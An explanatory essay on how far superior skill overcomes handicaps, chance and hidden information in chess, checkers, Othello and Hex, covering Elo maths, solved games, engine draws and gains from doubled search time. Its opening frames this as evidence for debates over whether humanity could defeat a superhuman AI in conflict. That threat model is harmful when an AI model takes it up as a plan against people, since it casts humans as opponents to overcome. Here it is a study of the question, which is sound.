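# How far skill can overcome handicaps, luck and hidden information in games, and what this suggests about AI and humanity

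## How skill, handicaps and luck are measured

In chess, Go and other games of skill, a stronger player can give a weaker opponent a real chance by accepting a handicap, which is a disadvantage at the start, such as a missing piece. Chess players also call this giving odds, and it was popular in the 18th and 19th centuries, when people often played for money. Computer programs now play chess and many other games far better than any human, so handicap games between people and programs can measure how large a disadvantage a much better player can overcome.

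How far skill can overcome a handicap matters to people who debate the risks of advanced AI. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that we can't expect to beat a superior mind, whatever the details of the fight. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can beat even the best chess program if the program starts without its queen, and that enough extra resources might likewise let humanity win.

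### The Elo formula

To test either claim, one needs a measure of how much better one player is than another. The standard measure in chess is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A rating means nothing by itself; only the difference between two ratings counts. If a player stands D points above an opponent, the formula gives that player's expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

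E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. The ratio of the higher-rated player's expected score to the opponent's is 10^(D/400), where D is the rating difference, so every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) sets the constant K at 10 for players who have reached a rating of 2400 and at 20 or 40 for most others. A player who keeps scoring higher than expected gains points until their expected score matches their results.

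Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* sets out a simple model of a chess game from which the formula can be derived. In each game, each player's performance is a random number drawn from a lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that peaks at the player's rating, and the higher number wins. The curve has the same width for every player. A 2500 player would perform between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time. Berg calls the model restrictive, because it has no room for draws and strong players may well vary less than weak ones, but finds that it fits human games reasonably well.

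The amateur player titotal estimated a personal rating of about 1100 and used 3549 for Stockfish 14, an engine (a chess-playing program) far stronger than any human player. The amateur's D is 1100 − 3549 = −2449. Since 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million, the expected score is roughly 1 in 1.3 million. Against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2853, the same calculation gives 1 in 24,000.

### Why the one-in-a-million figure is crude

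titotal warned that such estimates are crude at large differences. They are cruder than the warning suggests, for several separate reasons.

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can differ from the chance of winning. One point in 1.3 million games could mean one win, or two draws and no wins.

There is also little data on very large rating differences. FIDE's official table lists the favourite's expected score as 1.0 once the difference passes 735 points. A player who wins every game could be any distance ahead, so FIDE calls the corresponding difference "indeterminate" and enters 800 by convention. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) examined 1.54 million FIDE-rated games and found that favourites scored about 98% to 100% at differences of 700 to 900 points. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a later count by Sonas of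 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, dropping seven points where FIDE's table predicts four at most. The predictions are therefore somewhat off even at differences of 600 to 900 points, and titotal's difference is more than two and a half times as large.

At very large rating gaps, the amateur's estimated chance depends heavily on the choice of curve. Elo originally assumed that performances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, and FIDE's table is still based on that assumption. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula above as a close approximation to the table, which is true in the middle of the range. But at a gap of 2,449 points, the formula gives the amateur a 1 in 1.3 million chance, while the normal curve gives less than 1 in 10^17, and no amateur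 will ever play enough games to show which is closer.

The rating scale has also been too wide. Sonas found that in 3,180 games with a difference of exactly 240 points, the favourites scored about 76%, not the 80% the formula predicted. That is the expected score for a 200-point lead, and he found the same six-to-five ratio between actual and effective leads across the range. He later concluded in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* (2024) that FIDE ratings were "too spread out". FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 based on his proposal (FIDE, *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, 2025). Shrinking titotal's difference by a sixth would raise the amateur's expected score tenfold, to about 1 in 126,000, but nobody has checked the correction at such a large rating difference.

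The two ratings also come from different populations. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, while titotal's 1100 came from an online calculator that converts ratings on the chess server Lichess. The Computer Chess Index (2026) project, which runs bots on Lichess to connect its engine ratings with human ones, describes the two scales as not directly comparable. Even one engine can have several ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), from a group of volunteer testers, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on another.

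Berg compared about 2.1 million human games with nearly 100,000 engine games and found that human underdogs do better than the Elo formula predicts, while weaker engines do worse. A single rating per player also cannot describe a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity (2024)* shows that ratings can still settle in that case, but the values they settle on depend on who plays whom.

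The figure of "1 in 1.3 million" is best read as meaning that the amateur loses, because the chances in a real game would probably depend on things outside the model. titotal thought that a win over Stockfish on equal terms would mean the amateur had stumbled on a bug in its code, and that a win over Carlsen would depend on whether Carlsen was drunk.

### What a handicap is worth

A missing piece changes the expected score, so its effect can be expressed in rating points. This is done with the performance rating, which is the rating that would predict the score a player actually made. Under FIDE's title regulations (2023), it equals the opponents' average rating plus a number from a table. For a score of 75%, that number is 193, so a player who scores 75% against opponents averaging 2000 has a performance rating of 2193.

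A handicap's rating value is the number of rating points by which it lowers the stronger player's performance. The mildest handicap in chess is moving second, which the rules require of one side. Berg put the advantage of moving first at about 35 points in human games and 39 in engine games.

Larger handicaps are often easier to measure by finding the break-even point, the opponent's rating at which the handicap makes the expected score 50%. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, was rated about 2400 and had played many games against students in which he started without one of his knights. He put his break-even point at around 1800, so at that level the knight was worth about 600 points.

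Kaufman thought this number depends on how strong the players are. When the weaker player is around the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), he put the knight at about a thousand points. He guessed that an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Between average eight-year-olds, it might be worth 50 points. These are a strong player's impressions, not measurements, but there is an obvious reason for the pattern. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so being a piece ahead is less likely to decide the game. As a child, titotal lost many games to a father who started without his queen. As an adult, titotal knew how to use the extra queen and beat Stockfish at the same odds, even though Stockfish is vastly stronger than the father.

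A handicap's value in Elo points therefore depends on which two players are playing, so one cannot measure it at one level and subtract it from a rating at another.

### Perfect play and playing the opponent

Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate from almost every position, using a procedure taught in beginners' books. Even a perfect engine playing the lone king would lose from those positions to anyone who had learned the procedure.

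The value of a game or position is the result when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play never worsens the result a player can guarantee from a position, whatever the opponent does. A handicap can change the value of the starting position, say from a draw to a loss, and the stronger player can then draw or win only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Rating differences also shrink as players approach perfection. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities (2025)* describes how the ratings of the best correspondence players, whose games nearly always end in draws, stagnated and could no longer be used to tell them apart.

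In a lost position, every legal move is perfect by the definition above, because no move can make the guaranteed result worse than a loss. A move that allows mate next turn is as perfect as one that sets a difficult trap. A player whose handicap leaves them in a lost position therefore needs to choose moves by considering what the particular opponent is likely to get wrong.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the choice between equilibrium and exploitative play. Count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability averages 0.5 against any opponent. This is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, the equilibrium player still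 averages 0.5 and gains nothing from the opponent's preference for rock. A player who always chooses paper wins half the games and ties a quarter, for an average of 0.625, which is equivalent to an Elo lead of almost 90 points. This exploitative play is risky, because an opponent who notices it and switches to scissors wins every game.

A player can compromise by choosing at random half the time and playing paper the other half. This strategy averages about 0.56 against the rock-lover and at least 0.25 against any opponent.

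Rock-paper-scissors is unusual in that an equilibrium player gains nothing from a biased opponent. In chess, an engine that assumes the best replies still gains when its opponent leaves a queen open to capture. But it may pass up a good trap because a perfect opponent would avoid it, even when a human might fall for it.

### Handicap, chance and hidden information

A starting disadvantage, chance and hidden information can each stop the better player from winning. They work differently enough that we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

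Playing more games does not reduce a handicap. If an engine without its queen loses nine games in ten to some opponent, it will lose about 900 games of a thousand-game match.

Dice and card deals make a player's results vary around an average, and skill raises that average. A player who wins 55% of single games, with no draws, comes out ahead in about 82% of hundred-game matches and more than 99.9% of thousand-game matches. The same game can therefore look like mostly luck over an evening but mostly skill over a year. For a one-off contest, the short-run odds are the ones that matter.

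Hidden information means that one player knows facts about the state of the game that another does not. It limits what skill can achieve, because even the best decision on the known facts can turn out badly. It also rewards skills that chess does not require, such as bluffing and inferring what an opponent holds from their actions. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps or hurts the better player overall, though titotal listed secret information among the features of the real world that would favour the more intelligent side.

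Real games include every combination of luck and hidden information. Chess has neither. Backgammon has dice, but both players see the whole board. Stratego is a board game without dice in which each player sees only the blank backs of the enemy pieces. Poker has both, because the cards are shuffled and players can't see each other's hands.

### The kinds of evidence

Solved games, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play, show exactly what skill cannot change, but only games or endings simple enough to calculate can be solved. Tests between engines show how much strength extra thinking time adds, although neither side errs the way a human does. The most direct evidence comes from matches in which an engine gives a piece to a strong human, but these matches are few and short. Online servers supply many more games, but players choose when to take part, and the ratings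 come from a separate pool of players.

Researchers can use backgammon, poker and Stratego to study how dice, cards and hidden pieces affect the better player's advantage. In real-time strategy games, where both sides move at once and speed matters, they have had to limit how fast a program can act before they could attribute its wins to better decisions. Comparisons between games are the most relevant to the dispute about AI, because a queen's advantage in chess has no agreed equivalent outside chess.

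## Solved games, draws and the limit set by perfect play

No amount of skill can beat an opponent who plays perfectly from a position where that opponent can force at least a draw. Researchers have solved a few board games from the first move.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. For example, the first player wins with perfect play in Hex, a race to connect opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards. A weak solution includes a strategy that secures the result from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the result from every possible position. In games without chance or hidden information, a solution applies to every game played, but in a simple two-player version of poker that researchers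 have solved, it guarantees only an average result over many hands.

### Checkers

Checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Starting in 1989, Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end, because it could not store a result for every position.

The researchers worked backwards, starting with the positions that have a single piece on the board, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. Play from a two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position, whose result they already knew, or to a repetition, which is a draw. That gave them the results for two pieces, then three, and so on. By 2005 they had the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

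Other programs searched forward from the opening until the relevant lines of play reached this database. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces drops quickly.

The forward search could also skip most of the game. Proving that Black can draw requires only one good Black move at each turn, as long as it holds up against every White reply. For example, White has seven replies to Black's opening move from square 9 to square 13. One leads to a proven draw and the other six leave Black with a draw or better, so the opening move is worth exactly a draw. The researchers then showed that none of Black's six other opening moves wins, which required only one adequate White reply to each. They had to solve 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, and the forward search examined about 10^14 positions.

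Checkers is therefore a draw, and a program that follows the proof never loses with either colour. Independent checks have confirmed parts of the computation.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

The same group had built the program Chinook to challenge the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In their first title match, in London in 1992, Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and 33 were draws.

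The University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* describes the August 1994 rematch in Boston. The first six games were draws, though Chinook came close to winning the second. Tinsley then slept badly, asked to see a doctor, and resigned the match and the title, citing poor health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week. Chinook became champion by forfeit, and Tinsley died in April 1995.

So Tinsley and Chinook never settled which was better. Chinook was not yet perfect in 1994, because it had only part of the endgame database and no proof for the opening. A program with the finished proof could not have lost to Tinsley, but Tinsley could have drawn every game by making no mistakes. Of the 45 games in the two matches, 39 were draws.

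A drawn position can still be hard to play. Chinook's programmers had made it prefer drawn positions in which a human was likely to make a mistake. In April 1994 it played a test match against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, winning three games, drawing nine and losing none. In all three wins, Chinook had already reported that the game was a draw.

### The claimed solution of Othello

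Othello, in which players flip each other's discs, has about 10^28 possible positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution, in which perfect play again leads to a draw.

Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can arise ten moves into the game, when 50 of the 64 squares are empty, and picked 2,587 whose results would together prove the draw. To solve these, a modified version of the strong Othello program Edax solved about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares, searching some 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the code and results are public, so others can rerun the calculation.

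The checkers and Othello programs are perfect in that they never lose from the start of the game, but a much weaker player who blunders might still draw against them. The checkers proof may not contain the moves that win after a blunder, and Takizawa does not guarantee that the Othello software will take advantage of one either.

### Draws in top-level chess

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but thinks this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. The results of the best players suggest that perfect chess ends in a draw, but nobody can yet prove it.

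The clearest evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may consult engines. The 33rd world championship final ran from 2022 to 2025 and had 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins came about because the former champion A. S. Dronov died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, ahead of the six who had drawn with Dronov and were also unbeaten.

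The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws, according to Tani's 2026 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

Engines draw less often when they play each other at faster speeds. In early 2019 Stockfish played a 100-game match against Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Both started from the normal position and chose their own openings. Leela won 16 games, Stockfish won four, and 80 were draws, according to the blog post *S14 bonus match, Leela* (2019). Of the 50 games in which Leela had White, 30 began with the same 15 moves, counting each side's moves separately.

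Such matches between the top engines are now rare. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament, assigns the opening moves in nearly all its games. According to its openings FAQ, the Superfinal, the 100-game match for the title, sometimes starts with two games from the normal position.

### Why engine tournaments use unbalanced openings

An organiser learns little about which of two engines is better if their games keep ending in draws. To avoid this, the organiser can start each game from a position that favours one colour. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours, so that neither gains from the bias. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse side has outplayed the other.

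If the opening's bias is too small, both games end in draws, and if it is too large, each engine wins once with the favoured colour, so the pair is level either way. In its report on the 2022 Superfinal, the African Chess Confederation called an opening with too much bias "busted" and wrote that separating the top engines had required heavily biased openings for several years.

In the Superfinal that ended in early 2021, the organisers arranged the openings from least to most biased. Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and Leela won three (Sadler, in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*). The share of games with a winner rose from 14% to 40%.

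Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the scores of the Superfinals that Stockfish won. The early 2019 Superfinal had 81 draws in 100 games, and the 2026 one had only 36. The most likely reason for the fall is that the openings became more biased, so it doesn't show that engines now play worse or that chess is less drawish than people thought.

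Changing the starting position also affects how often games are drawn. In Fischer Random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Chessdom lists five Fischer Random TCEC finals that Stockfish won between 2019 and 2023, and 123 of their 220 games (56%) were draws.

### How draws compress ratings

When nearly all games are draws, even a clearly better player scores only slightly more than half. Suppose two players draw 98% of their games and one of them wins all the rest. That player's score is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 rating points under the Elo formula. More generally, if a share d of the games are draws, the rating gap cannot exceed 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).

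| Share of games drawn | Best possible score | Largest possible Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The choice of openings therefore changes the measured gap between the same two players. In the 2019 match from the normal starting position, Leela scored 56%, a lead of about 42 Elo points. In the Superfinal a few weeks earlier, with assigned openings, Stockfish had beaten Leela by 50.5 to 49.5, a lead of 3 or 4 Elo points.

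Draws narrow the gap in results only when the weaker player is good enough to avoid losing. Stockfish wins most games against weaker engines from the normal starting position. In a small TCEC test around 2022, it won 17 of 24 games against engines from the lowest leagues and drew the other seven.

### Estimates of a maximum rating

If the best engines are close to perfect, it seems the highest possible rating should not be far above theirs. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Laskos guessed around 2017 that it would be 3700 to 3800 on CCRL, the rating list kept by the volunteer testers mentioned earlier. Laskos expected that at that level the engine Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from extra thinking time.

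An engine that can no longer beat itself is not necessarily close to perfect, because two copies of one program have the same blind spots. If neither copy can find a certain kind of winning plan, their games will end in draws even if such a plan exists.

Another member of the forum, writing as Ajedrecista, tried to find the ceiling by fitting a curve to an engine's gains from eight successive doublings of its thinking time. The curve levelled off about 863 points above the engine's strength at the shortest time setting. This result depends heavily on the curve's assumed top score, which also determines whether the rating has a maximum at all. Ajedrecista first set the top score at 100%, which allows the rating to rise forever, but this fitted the data badly. Lowering it to 99.3% improved the fit and produced the 863-point figure.

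In November 2020 another member pointed out that Stockfish 12 was already rated about 3700 on one of the CCRL lists and had still lost 13 of its 1,390 games there. Laskos then withdrew the guess. A rating depends on the openings, the opponents and how the list counts draws, so there is no single maximum to estimate.

Laskos also saw a deeper problem, which is that perfect play limits results in chess but does not correspond to any particular Elo number. An engine with a complete table of the result of every chess position would never lose from a drawn position, but if it picked among the drawing moves without regard to the opponent, it would let many weaker engines draw. Its rating could end up below that of an imperfect engine that sets traps. A perfect engine that also set traps might beat every imperfect opponent again and again, and then nothing would limit its rating.

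### Mistakes engines still make

TCEC's results prove that the best engines are not perfect, even though nobody knows the right result of most positions. Each opening has a fixed result under perfect play, and the engines play it once from each side. If both played perfectly, White would get the same result in both games, each engine would score one point out of two, and the whole match would end 50–50. Stockfish won the 2026 Superfinal 59–41, so Reckless, the challenger, must have lost more points through mistakes than Stockfish did.

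Engines misjudge fortresses, positions in which the side with less material has set up a defence that the other side can't break through. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a constructed example in which White has extra pieces but no way in, and Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see that this is a draw. Stockfish rates it as clearly winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the draw that follows 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Leela does no better on such positions.

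A commenter on the essay explained why the error persists. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that code for detecting them hasn't added enough strength to be worth the complexity.

These cases are rare, but they do occur in real games. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that two games in the Superfinal that ended in January 2025 reached a fortress with a rook holding out against a queen. In one of them, Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while. In another game of that match, Stockfish's evaluation showed a win while Leela's was close to level, so at least one of them must have been badly wrong. The blog calls disagreements of that size quite rare.

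### Winning from a lost position

A chess player who starts without a rook is almost certainly in a lost position, though nobody has proved this. The opponent can trade off the other pieces one for one until only the extra rook is left, and king and rook against a lone king is a known win. The main exception is a fortress, a position that a player can hold for a draw despite having less material, but it is hard to see how the weaker side could force one from the start of the game.

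An engine a rook down can win or draw only if its opponent makes a mistake. For the opponent, any move that keeps the win is good enough, even if it isn't the best, and with a large advantage there are usually many such moves.

Even so, keeping a win to the end can be difficult. Suppose a player with a won position has a 1% chance of throwing the win away on each move. That player keeps the win about 67% of the time over 40 moves, and 45% over 80. If the risk is 5% a move, the chance of lasting 40 moves falls to 13%. This is a toy calculation, since some moves are much harder than others, but it shows how the handicapped side can use its skill, by prolonging the game and steering towards positions where mistakes are more likely.

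In one extreme checkers position, with ten pieces on the board, the winning side needs 140 moves of its own to force the win. A player with a 1% risk of error on each move would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

Nine Men's Morris, an old board game in which players capture pieces by getting three in a row, has been fully solved. The program described in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) has the result of every position and also takes account of how hard each one is to play. It chooses the moves that put off defeat longest when it is losing, and in a drawn position it heads for endings where the opponent will struggle to find the moves that keep the draw. Once it had steered a game towards one such type of ending, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

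One mistake by the opponent may not be enough for the handicapped side to win, because it may only turn a lost position into a drawn one. The opponent then has to make another. This is one reason the size of a handicap matters even when the position is already lost. In chess, a player missing either a rook or a queen is certain to lose to a perfect opponent, but the player missing a queen usually needs a human opponent to make more mistakes, or worse ones.

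## How much stronger engines get when search time doubles

Thinking time is the easiest handicap to measure, because an engine can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that gets twice as long. Both copies have the same knowledge of chess, so the result measures the value of the extra search. Testers convert the score to a rating difference, D, with the inverted Elo formula D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)), where E is the score of the copy with more time. A score of 60% corresponds to a gain of 70 points. Some tests instead double the number of nodes (positions examined) or let one copy search one ply (a move by one side) deeper.

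Ken Thompson ran the first well-known tests in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle. He played versions of Belle against each other in 20-game matches, with one searching a ply deeper than the other. The four-ply version scored 16 points out of 20 against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14.5 against the four-ply. Thompson then ran matches between every pair of versions from four to nine plies. The rule of thumb at the time was that each extra ply added 250 rating points. Each ply took about five and a half times as much computation as the last, so the rule implied roughly 100 points per doubling of speed. Thompson found that the gains were smaller than this once Belle's rating passed 2000. But a 20-game match has a margin of error of more than 100 points, and Thompson said in 2005 that the data had not shown where the curve would level off.

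### Gains in modern engines

Later testers could play far more games. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller doubled Komodo 9.3's time per game eight times and played 3,000 games at each step, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*. The first doubling, from 10 to 20 seconds, raised the engine's rating by 144 points. The last, from about 21 to 43 minutes, raised it by 51.

In October 2021, Ed Schröder's computer chess site rebel13.nl published similar tests of eleven engines at 1 to 16 seconds per move. The table shows four of them, along with Komodo 9.3 and an earlier series for Houdini 3.

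| Engine | Range of search | Elo gained at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4.1 million nodes per move | 303, 280, 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115, 93, 79 |
| Komodo 9.3 | 10 seconds to 43 minutes per game | 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59, 51 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 121, 114, 124, 112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 88, 81, 74, 54 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 55, 47, 44, 34 |
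| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 16 seconds per move | 37, 35, 15, 27 |

The dip to 15 for Stockfish 14 is probably noise, since the matches involving 16 seconds averaged only 250 games each. Another table on the site puts Dragon's total gain at 281 points, which looks like a mistake. Dragon at 16 seconds scored 74.4% against Dragon at one second, which corresponds to a gain of 185 points, close to the 180 in the table above.

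Fruit 2.1 is about 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14, and its gains hardly fell. So the decline depends on how strong an engine already is, and a weak engine's search time can double several times before the gains start to shrink.

The newest figures come from Stockfish's developers, who tested Stockfish 14, with extra time, against Stockfish 17, which is about three years newer. Each match had more than 70,000 games. They used two sets of openings, one balanced and one that favours one colour.

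| Stockfish 17's time per game | Openings | Stockfish 14's gain per doubling, from equal time to 4 times as much | Its gain from 4 to 8 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | unbalanced | 38 | 42 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | balanced | 26 | 12 |

The programmer Uri Blass (2026) claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top chess engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. That is close to true in the table's last row, but not in the others. The choice of openings alone can change the gain from a doubling by a factor of three, so Laskos, whose guess at a maximum rating came up earlier, stopped making general statements about it.

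These matches also show how large a time handicap better software can overcome. In the faster games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17. In the slower games it needed about 16 times as much, because each doubling of time helped less.

### Stockfish on old computers

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) cut back a modern engine's search to estimate how well it would have played on older computers. In 1997 it took an IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, would have played at the same level on a 1994 home computer with a 486 processor. Better software had made up for having 100 to 1,000 times less computing power.

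Hippke repeated the work in 2021 with a series of matches, each between Stockfish 8 and a copy with half its time. At the longest search times, halving the time weakened the engine by only 14 points, though that match had just 100 games. The losses grew much larger as search times got shorter. Hippke used published speeds to relate the search times to processors from different years. Stockfish examines about 1,000 positions per second on a 1989 processor and about 71 million on a good one from 2021.

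Adding up the gains from successive doublings can give the wrong total. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, three doublings gave Stockfish 9 gains of 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in total. But when the copy with eight times as much time played the slowest copy directly, it did only 253 points better. For Dragon, adding up the gains gave 154 points, less than the 185 from a direct match between the copies with the most and least time. An error of this size would shift Hippke's date by a few years at most, so the main result still seems to hold.

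The relationship between search time and strength may not be the same for every kind of engine. Hippke found that engines built around neural networks lose more on slow hardware than classical ones do. There is also less evidence on how an old engine would do on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a major rating list had no entries for an old engine running on modern hardware.

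### Why each doubling gains less

People often explain the falling gains by the exponential growth of the search tree. An engine that examines an average of b moves at each ply needs about b^d nodes to look d plies ahead, so doubling the nodes adds log 2 / log b plies. For Belle, b was around 5.5, so a doubling added about 0.4 of a ply. Modern engines skip most moves as unpromising. For Stockfish 17 at a depth of 30, b is about 1.7, so a doubling adds more than one ply.

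In this formula every doubling adds the same depth, which explains why testers count doublings instead of seconds. But the formula can't explain why later doublings gain less, because if each ply were worth the same number of points, the gain per doubling would stay constant.

However, each extra ply adds less strength as the search gets deeper. In tests published on rebel13.nl, Stockfish 9 played copies of itself that searched one ply deeper. The extra ply was worth 254 points from depth 8 to 9, 66 points from 16 to 17, and about 30 points around depth 25.

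One reason is that extra search helps only when it changes the move. The programmer Christopher Whittington argued in reply to Blass that the chances to switch moves become rarer the longer a search goes on. Researchers study this with "go-deep" experiments, where they record how often a program changes its move as it searches the same position more deeply. Guid and Bratko (2007) did this with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline in changes depends on how good the position is for the player and on the quality of the program's evaluation, its built-in estimate of who stands better. The phase of the game and the amount of material left also had some effect.

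The later engine tests fit the effect of evaluation. Stockfish 11, which used a hand-written evaluation, gained more than twice as much from the first doubling of search time as Stockfish 14, which used a neural network. The neural network's better evaluation often favours the right move early in the search, which leaves less for deeper search to correct.

Draws are the other main reason. In Strangmüller's tests, the share of drawn games rose from 49% at the first doubling to 77% at the last. The copy with less time won between 4% and 6% of games throughout, but at later doublings it drew many games it would previously have lost. A high share of draws compresses rating differences, as explained in the section on solved games.

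We can estimate how much of the decline comes from draws by leaving them out. At the first doubling, the Komodo with more time won 7.7 games for each one it lost, and at the last doubling it won 4.3. Counting only these decisive games, the gain would fall from 355 points to 254, or 28%, while the actual gain fell by 65%. Draws therefore account for most of the decline but not all of it.

The Stockfish developers' data support the same conclusion. In balanced openings, going from four to eight times as much time was worth 26 Elo points in the faster games and 12 in the slower ones. The developers also use a measure that ignores pairs of games in which both engines scored the same. On that measure, the gain fell only slightly, from 61 points to 53. These are not ordinary Elo points, so only the change in the gain matters here.

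The draws are a real obstacle to winning, though, not just a flaw in the measurement. An opponent who can now hold a draw can keep a player from winning a particular game, whichever scale the tester prefers.

More search can also bring little benefit at the start of the curve. Stockfish 9 gained only about 20 points from each of its second and third plies, because it skips so many moves that a very shallow search misses a lot. Blass described an artificial game whose winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations from the final position, 50 moves deep, is odd or even. Calculating that would take so long that an engine would do no better with two hours than with one. Doubling search time helps most somewhere in between, where an engine searches deeply enough to tell good moves from bad but still makes plenty of mistakes.

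### Self-play and other opponents

Engine testers generally expect self-play to overstate how much an engine would gain against other opponents. Two copies of an engine evaluate positions in the same way, so they differ mainly in search depth, and the copy with less time rarely has anything to offset its shallower search. Against an unrelated engine, some games are decided by differences in evaluation, such as whether a certain pawn structure is strong or weak, and more time may not remove those differences. Two copies also fail to exploit the blind spots they share.

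It is hard to tell how much self-play overstates the gain from extra time. On rebel13.nl, Stockfish 14 gained an average of 25 points per doubling in self-play when its time rose from two to eight seconds per move. In the developers' slower games against Stockfish 17, with balanced openings and roughly similar times, it gained 26 points per doubling. These results show no overstatement, but the hardware differed, and Stockfish 17 descends from Stockfish 14, so the two engines probably misjudge many of the same positions.

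Ordinary rating lists can't show how much extra time helps either, because every engine on a list gets the same amount of time. When testers at the rating group CEGT allowed five times as long for 40 moves, Stockfish 9's rating rose by five points and Houdini 6's fell by 17 (rebel13.nl collected the figures in 2018). Both engines and their opponents surely played better with the extra time, so the ratings don't show how much either engine improved.

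A human loses to a strong engine on equal terms whether or not its search time is doubled. When the engine starts a piece down against a human, more search can sometimes make its play worse, because it passes up good traps.

### Hex, Go and other games

A game of Hex always has a winner, so Hex helps to separate the effect of search from the effect of draws. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself with the help of a search. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training and had the versions for each board size play 1,024 games against one another. The program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, fixed the top of the rating scale.

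In Jones's experiments with Hex, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks reached perfect play. That is about 150 points per doubling, or a 70% win rate against a player with half the compute. Jones's rough rule is that a player with twice the compute wins two games in three. The same is true of a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. Jones thought that Hex players might likewise have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but treated the match as a coincidence until someone tests other games.

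*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same kind of steady gain from training in Connect Four and Pentago. Both games allow draws, so gains can stay constant over a wide range even when draws are possible.

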